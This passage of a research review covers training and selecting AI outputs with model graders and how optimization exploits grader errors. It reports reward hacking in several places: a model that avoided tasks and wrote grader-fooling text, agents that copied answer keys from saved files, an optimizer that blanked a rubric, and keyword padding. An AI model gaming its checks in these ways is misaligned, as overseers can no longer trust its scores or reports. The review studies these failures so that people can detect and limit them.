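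Checking whether a model has changed may be even easier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that the grader needn't be as capable as the model, because its errors cancel if they are the same before and after the change. In a check, the method found no difference between two samples from the same model. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but it doesn't show that the grader's errors stay the same when the model changes. If a new version's mistakes are more plausible, a weaker grader will miss more of them and may record an improvement. According to the paper, the method also can't detect changes in the grader's blind spots, and a model that recognizes the test and behaves differently during it would mislead any grader, however capable.

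## Training models on grades given by models

A grader that misses many mistakes may still be useful for training, as long as it tends to give better answers higher scores. The direct way to check is to train a model on the grader's scores and then test that model.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a loop that is simple enough to follow step by step. Llama 2 70B both wrote the answers and graded them:

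1. A separate model wrote new prompts in the style of human-written examples.
2. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. Llama graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the researchers averaged the three grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair, unless they tied.
5. The researchers trained Llama on the pairs, and the updated model began the next round.

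If the four answers to a prompt average 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.0, the pair consists of the 4.3 and the 2.0, and the other two answers go unused. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the winner of each pair more likely and the loser less likely. Write $y_w$ for the winner, $y_l$ for the loser, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before the round and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. For each pair, training reduces the loss

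$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model has to stay to the old one. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in this experiment, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.63. The formula contains no term for whether the winner is actually better, so a wrongly ranked pair makes the worse answer more likely.

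Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to train R1, needs new grades throughout training. Training in repeated rounds on preference pairs takes less compute because the grades can be collected once per round.

Someone also has to grade the trained model. A higher score from the grader that supplied the rewards is weak evidence of improvement, because training pushes the model towards whatever that grader scores highly. A different AI grader is a better test, but it may score the same things highly. Answer keys, test programs and experts who took no part in the training give the strongest evidence.

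### Models that reward themselves

Developers used AI feedback to train models before this loop. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model criticize and revise answers according to written principles, and used its feedback to train a separate reward model. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Yuan and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that it worked about as well as training on human feedback. But the reward model stayed fixed while the main model improved. Using one model to both answer and grade might let the grading improve as well.

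The loop still started with human data. Llama was first trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. After this training, GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time. This rose to 15.4% after one round of training on its own grades and 20.4% after the second and final round.

Llama also became a better grader, though mostly because of the human data. Without the grading examples, it ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 65.1% of the time. The examples raised agreement to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-grading added only 3.0 points.

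On tests with answer keys, however, Llama's accuracy fell over the two rounds from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school math, from 57.5% to 53.1% on hard science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. It barely changed on MMLU. Llama's answers also more than doubled in length, which may have led GPT-4 to favor them. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later versions, so the improvement probably didn't just reflect GPT-4's own preferences. The model seems to have become better at writing answers that readers like without becoming more accurate. The training prompts were mostly general requests, so there was little reason to expect better math.

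*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested whether such a loop would improve a model more if it also trained the model to grade. The smaller Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. It then compared its judgments of the same answer and picked the one it rated more accurate. The researchers turned these choices into preference pairs too, to train the model's grading as well as its answers. To keep answers from getting longer, they used the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring answer as the loser.

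The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains answering only | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Trains answering and grading | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The loop that trained only answering had nearly stopped improving by the fourth round, while the other loop was still improving when the experiment ended. This fits Sun and colleagues' equations, which predict that a loop levels off when answering improves faster than grading. But the evidence is one flat round in one experiment, and both rows depend on GPT-4's judgments.

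These methods remained weak at math. To address this, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model grade individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers.

### Rubrics as rewards

Telling a grader to score answers to a medical question from 0 to 5 for general helpfulness gives it little guidance. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the grader a separate rubric for each question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A model used this answer to write a rubric with seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the right formula and recommending about 150 units.

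Gunjal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to grade. They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The first adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total possible. An essential criterion is worth 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. An answer that used the right formula and the patient's data but recommended all 780 units at once might meet two criteria. It would get 1.7 of the 5.3 possible points, a reward of 0.32 for potentially harmful advice. In the second method, which worked better overall, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so it can rate such an answer as low as 1.

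Gunjal and colleagues then trained the student with different kinds of help for the grader to find out what the grader needs to see. They tested the student on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Grader's help during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
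| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The reference answers added 3.9 points to the AI-written rubrics, which then did about as well as the human ones. But two-thirds of the total gain came from rubrics that a model wrote without any reference. The rubric writer didn't have to be a strong model, since the student still reached 31.9% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen 2.5 7B. Breaking a judgment into parts may therefore make a weak grader more useful, even without adding new knowledge.

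However, GPT-4o-mini gave both the rewards and the final HealthBench scores. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the student may partly have learned how to satisfy checklists. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, is a more independent test. On that exam, a student trained on rubrics for science questions beat one trained on plain ratings by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The smaller gain is better evidence that the student learned something besides how to get high scores from its grader.

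*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a later study that used program checks as the reward for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either kind of reward alone.

### Graders that reason before they score

Another way to improve the reward is to train a generative reward model, such as DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes a critique before it gives a verdict.

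Reasoning doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model picked the better answer in 86.0% of pairs on RewardBench, while a larger model that outputs only a number did so in 95.1%. But on the hard part of another benchmark, RMBench, DeepSeek's model scored 57.0% and the larger model 44.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so something about the worse answers must have misled the larger model.

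Liu and colleagues did much better on the hard pairs by training a model to write short rubrics. They gave a large model pairs of answers, each with a known winner. It listed the strengths and flaws of each answer, quoting the relevant passages, and condensed the differences into a rubric. The researchers kept a rubric only if a grader using it picked the known winner. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics in the same way, using only 3,000 pairs.

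With these rubrics, a grader of the same size got 81.1% of the hard pairs right without any training of its own, and training it too made no difference. The outside information came from the preference labels and the larger model. These figures measure the grader's accuracy, not the gain from training on its judgments.

### Grading the grader

DeepSeek went further in mathematics by training a grader, a second model to check the grader, and a model that writes proofs. A program that compares final answers can't check whether the reasoning behind them is sound, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, or 0 if it had fatal flaws. The grader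 had to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score without seeing a reference solution.

If the expert's score is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the grader earns $1-|s'-s|$. This reward has a loophole. A grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The researchers closed it by having experts score the grader's critiques and training another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The grader's reward became

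$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot(1-|s'-s|)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required layout and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score. If the grader gives the right score but invents the flaw, a low $R_{\text{meta}}$ now reduces its reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier that helped to train the grader also made this measurement.

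The model that writes the proofs has to assess its own work as well. Before this training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them. If the layout is right, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score $s$ for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gave itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is now the quality of its self-assessment. If a proof is worthless and the writer claims it is perfect, the reward is 0. If the writer accurately describes what is wrong, the reward is 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The writer therefore does best by finding its own mistakes and fixing them before it finishes.

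As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the experts took longer to score each proof. For the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The grader wrote several independent critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the flaws they described were real. If it confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof got the score those critiques gave it. If it confirmed no critiques at all, the proof got full marks. The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In quality checks, its scores agreed well with those of experts, but a proof with a flaw that every critique missed would enter the next grader's training data marked as correct.

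Experts judged that the final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Because people graded the proofs, these results are strong evidence that the finished system works.

We can't tell from the contest scores how much of that success came from training on AI grades, because the scores also reflect a search for good proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best ones up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 critiques. If each critique had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, the flaw would survive all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. But if the grader could never detect that kind of flaw, more critiques wouldn't help. The scores also don't separate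 the effect of the automatic training rounds from that of the expert-labeled ones. In a comparison without the search, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own grader decided which proofs were correct.

### Closing the loop

Researchers can measure what outside answers contribute by running the same training with and without them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. In a two-person puzzle, Alice might say that Bob lies, while Bob says that they both tell the truth. Bob's claim can't be true, because then Alice's would be true too and Bob would be a liar. So Bob lies and Alice tells the truth. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers.

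The model, Gemma 3 4B, wrote eight answers to each puzzle and graded each one 16 times. In the main setup, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of its grades were favorable and as wrong if at most 40% were. The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and trained the model on the pairs, as in the self-rewarding loop. In parallel experiments, they replaced the model's grades with an answer key. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles, measured against the answer key in both sets of experiments.

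| Training on puzzles with 2–3 people | Further training on puzzles with 4–5 people | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own grades | None | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Own grades | Own grades | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Answer key | None | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Answer key | Own grades | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Own grades | Answer key | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3% | 28.2% |

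Self-grading clearly helped, and the gains are real because the test was scored against an answer key. On small puzzles, the model's own grades prepared it for the next stage as well as the key did, since both routes led to 53.3%. But the key was much more useful on larger puzzles. After the model had learned the small puzzles from the key, its own grades on the larger ones added only 1.4 points, while the key added 6.7. The 1.4 points may overstate the gain, because the table shows the best result from four passing thresholds.

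Gemma did become a better grader. On a sample of 100 answers to the small puzzles, it first accepted 26 of the 50 right ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and only 9 of the wrong ones. This supports the premise that better models are better graders. But further rounds on the same puzzles brought smaller and smaller gains, with overall accuracy rising from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%.

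The training also did little to expand what the model could solve. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 78.0% of them at least once before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Luck inflates both figures, since a puzzle with five people has only 32 possible answers, and 32 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. But the pattern was the same on math problems, where lucky guesses are less likely. One-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while success within 32 attempts rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%. This fits sharpening, in which the model gives its good answers more often but finds few new ones.

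For a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, training on its own grades came much closer to matching training with the answer key. The model used its own feedback to revise wrong answers, and the researchers paired each wrong attempt with the revision that the model judged correct. Training on these pairs raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% using the answer key. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision, perhaps because it spoiled nearly as many right answers as it fixed. The gap between training on a model's own grades and training with the answer key may close as models grow. However, the 12B model trained only on the small puzzles, where even the 4B model's grades were useful, so the result doesn't show whether it could teach itself to solve the larger ones.

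Self-grading also helped less on ordinary math. After training on 20,000 of its own preference pairs from a broader collection of problems, the 4B model gained 1 to 3 points on three math tests and nothing on a fourth. The collection included proofs and open-ended science questions, which the model may not have been able to grade reliably.

### Letting the model write the problems

A model that can't grade its own answers to hard problems may still be able to write problems that a program can grade. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to questions about cause and effect. A model writes a short Python program in which some variables affect others. For example, a drug might activate a protein that shrinks a tumor, and the question might be how large the tumor would have been if the patient had taken the drug. Running the program with the drug switched on gives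 an answer that is correct for that program, even if its medical assumptions are wrong.

Qwen 2.5 7B wrote its own programs, tried to answer questions about them without running them, and then trained on its correct solutions. Its accuracy on new programs written by GPT-5, averaged over programs with one to ten variables, rose from 29% to 35%. When GPT-5 wrote the training programs as well, accuracy reached 36%, so a much stronger problem writer made almost no difference. On the hardest questions, which involved ten variables, accuracy rose only from about 4% to 8%.

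This is good evidence of self-improvement, because neither the training labels nor the test scores depended on a language model's judgment. The method required a Python interpreter, prompts in which the researchers specified what a valid program looks like, and automatic checks that rejected invalid programs. It can't label open-ended work such as essays or research proposals.

Astorga and colleagues call their finding a "one-step bootstrapping result". The model wrote one collection of programs and trained on it, but the improved model didn't then write a harder collection. They expect repeating the process to reach a ceiling, since a model can learn only from the kinds of programs it can write. The automatic checks reject programs that don't run, but not valid programs that are repetitive. A test over many rounds would have to measure whether each new model writes more varied and more difficult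 programs than the last.

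## What happens when a system is optimized against its grader

Agreement studies and error-detection tests measure a grader on answers that weren't selected for their scores. Best-of-n selection and training both favor answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the grader overrates them. With enough optimization, the score may keep rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall, which is called overoptimization.

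Suppose several answers are equally good, and the grader scores each one a point too high or a point too low with equal probability. The average error for a single answer is zero. If the system draws two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, that score is too high three times out of four, so its average error is +0.5. With five answers, it is +0.94. The grader is equally accurate in each case, but the average error grows because the system picks the highest score from a larger set.

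Real answers also differ in quality. Let each score be $s=q+e$, where the true quality $q$ and the error $e$ are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from such a curve, the winner's score averages $\sqrt2\,m_n$, and half of that is error:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{winner}}]=\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{winner}}]=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}$$

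| Candidates | Winner's average error | Winner's average quality | Average quality if 1 answer in 1,000 fools the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

In the two middle columns, the winner is only half as good as its score suggests, but a longer search still finds better answers. Errors of this kind can't explain a decline in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that when quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, expected quality always rises with the score.

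Quality falls only if the errors are larger or more concentrated at the top of the scale. The last column assumes that one answer in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but always gets the top score. A set of 10 candidates includes at least one such answer 1% of the time, and a set of 1,000 does 63% of the time.

### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

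They measured how far optimization had moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the original model and $\pi$ the optimized one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and grows as the optimized model favors answers that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n selection it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 0.8 for the best of 4 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$ followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

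$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much quality the optimization gains at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the grader's errors then reduce it. The researchers fitted both constants to the data, and their values depend on the grader. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.0 with about 147 candidates and falls to 0.66 with 60,000.

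The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger graders and more training data gave better results, though graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger answering model gained less from optimization but didn't exploit the grader noticeably more.

Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train directly on preference pairs, like the one in the self-rewarding loop, though another simple curve fits about as well.

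### Good scores and bad choices

The decline also appears with newer models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer grade-school math questions and used a small reward model to pick the best of n answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

A grader can also choose badly among just four answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would consider usable. But choosing the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for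 guessing.

The overall correlation combines two skills, separating easy questions from hard ones and ranking answers to the same question. Suppose all answers to an easy question deserve a score of about 0.9 and all answers to a hard one about 0.3. A grader with only the first skill will correlate strongly with the right scores, but it can't pick the best of four answers to the same question. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

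Ties made this worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. When it compared the two answers side by side, ties nearly disappeared and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%, though some deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures. But with four answers and a strict grading budget, comparing every pair side by side did worse than scoring each answer separately.

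Landesberg also tested five graders on 500 of the prompts. GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, so the result for GPT-5 isn't a limit on all graders. All five graders' scores correlated less with the reference scores within prompts than overall. The reference scores came with the data and are only estimates of quality.

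A developer can easily overlook this weakness by testing on answers that differ too much in quality. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. An average over different kinds of task can mislead in the same way. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that met the paper's standard overall in a test of 485 comparisons. With a strict prompt, however, it chose the right answer in only 38% of the comparisons about following precise instructions, with ties counted as misses. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which meaningless outputs received high grades.

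### Training against a rubric

Rubrics break a judgment into small questions, which might leave a model fewer errors to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of models not used in the training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

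On ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its verdicts. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had begun to credit since the previous check. All three panel models rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The two measures aren't identical, but the contrast is what would result if training selected for answers that the grader misjudged. Many of the errors were simple, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

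With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly credited medical criteria, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with this grader was still improving when training ended. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Some of the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured with GPT-4o-mini may therefore have come from criteria that the grader credited wrongly.

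Using a better grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Rubric writers can't list every way an answer might mislead, but they can easily list what it should mention, and about 90% of these rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

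Other experiments had similar results. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality systematically fell as the total rubric score rose. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen 3 8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell by about 22 points from its peak.

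### Training against a grader that reasons

Graders that reason before they score are harder to exploit in obvious ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 design with modern models. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold grader and trained smaller Qwen 3 graders, some with reasoning and some without, on its scores. They then trained other models against these smaller graders.

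The old pattern recurred with the graders that didn't reason. Most of the models trained against them eventually got the highest possible score from their own grader, while the gold grader's scores fell. A larger grader delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. But models trained against the reasoning graders kept getting higher scores from the gold grader too.

The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from one of these models and found that it consistently avoided the task and instead wrote text that misled graders into scoring it highly. The text also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training but preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold grader's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

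Ordinary accuracy did not predict how training against the two kinds of grader would differ. A non-reasoning grader given rubrics from the gold grader had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.897 with the gold grader, and a smaller reasoning grader had 0.893. Training against the first led to the familiar decline in gold scores, while training against the second produced high gold scores.

The experiment also confirms that a stronger AI grader can share the training grader's errors. The declines that Mahmoud's and Yang's groups measured are more trustworthy than an improvement would have been, because a grader with those errors would probably have missed a decline. But their AI graders could still have penalized something that people wouldn't mind, such as length.

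### A case report from production

Overoptimization can also happen without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions and software kept the versions that scored best. Wahi used ten evaluation suites, nine for reviewing legal and commercial documents and one for rating code. The paper lists eleven kinds of failure in four groups: biased grading, faulty scoring software, wrong reference labels, and gaming of the score.

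In one suite of 47 contract cases, the agents passed 100%. They had found the expected answers in saved files and copied them. Without access to files, the same system passed 68%. A faulty case that no honest agent could pass exposed the cheating.

In another failure, a model meant to improve a grader that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric to apply, the grader returned text without ratings, and the software silently filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original grader's scores were. The software therefore promoted the placeholder rubric, and only a human reviewer caught the mistake.

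A more accurate grader would not have prevented either failure, since a copied answer does match the answer key, and the blank rubric won because of a software fault. Other failures did exploit the grader's judgment. In one, the optimizer had an agent fill its explanations with words the grader rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

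This case report by one author can't establish how common such failures are. All the systems used the same family of models, the pass rates came from single runs, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases. On the code suite, people had rated only 15 of the 54 items, and a model adjusted to match their ratings had labeled the other 39. Wahi collected the failures while building a product, and outsiders can't rerun the systems.

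The small sample matters most for Wahi's advice on improving graders. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric didn't help, but making the grader give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 23 of 54 items (43%) to 28 (52%). The original prompt had already reached 25.

### What limits the damage

The most dependable remedy is for people to check new outputs that were not used in the optimization. People found both the blank rubric and the answers that had fooled GPT-OSS-120B. Developers can also use human labels to decide when to stop optimizing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, expected true quality has at most one peak as best-of-n selection gets stronger. Developers need a sample of true quality scores to locate that peak, and such a sample is enough.

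Held-out test cases are not enough to show that a system has really improved if the same grader scores them. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on the 19 held-out ones. Even a large held-out set would only show that the system hadn't memorized particular cases, because a trick that fools the grader on every case raises both scores equally.

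A second remedy is to update the grader as the model changes. Training gradually makes the model's answers less like those the grader learned from, so Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new preference labels on the latest model's answers in each round and retrained the grader. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The models were very small, and a larger reward model supplied the labels that human raters would otherwise have to produce each round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids the need for new labels by giving more weight to the existing ones most relevant to the current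 model, and reports better results than training with a fixed grader.

Wahi mainly recommends giving automatic checks priority over the AI grader. For example, if software finds that a proposed change stops the system from producing readable output, the change is rejected even if an AI reviewer approves it. Wahi also includes test cases that a system can't pass without cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. In about 50 rounds of optimization, the automatic checks rejected or reversed changes 13 times. In six of those cases, the AI reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 89% to 33%.

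Probably at most ten of the listed catches were useful. The list includes the blank rubric, which the software had promoted, and two rejections that happened because the optimizer had been given different limits from those the software enforced. Some of the checks also depend on AI judgment, because in the suites with free-form answers, an AI grader produces the pass rate used to decide whether to keep a change.

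Developers can also limit the optimization itself. They usually do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, and didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent the decline with graders that don't reason. DeepSeek limited optimization more simply, by using preference-based rewards only near the end of training.

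How far it is safe to go depends on how much the grader has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true quality $\Delta$ can't exceed

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the grader's training data and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. A curve of this form fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters.

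Other warning signs take fewer resources to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely a model's answers were with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did, so the developers could have used it to decide roughly when to stop. The training grader's score wouldn't have helped them decide, because it kept rising until the end or nearly so.

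Yu and colleagues instead lowered the scores of unusual answers. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on grade-school math from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder reasoning tasks, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but choosing the most typical answer without using the grader gave 22.1%. A milder approach is to choose at random while favoring high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found only modest benefits.

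Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions, scores then fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, instead of 21.5. The peak barely changed, so stopping training at the peak would have worked better than finishing the run, with or without the omissions. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training begins.

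None of these methods adds a standard that the rubric's author forgot. Mechanical checks catch only the problems that someone wrote a rule for, and Wahi found no rule that would stop a grader from rejecting a correct explanation because it differs from the reference. An agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term in one contract, but the grader failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon. Wahi lists that kind of error as unsolved too.

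## Whether models can tell good AI research from bad

AI progress depends on research decisions, most of which can't be checked with a test program or an answer key. Someone has to judge which questions are worth asking, whether an experiment can answer them, and what its result means. To replace human checkers, model graders would have to make these judgments about as well as experts do, and experts often disagree with each other.

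### How consistent human reviewers are

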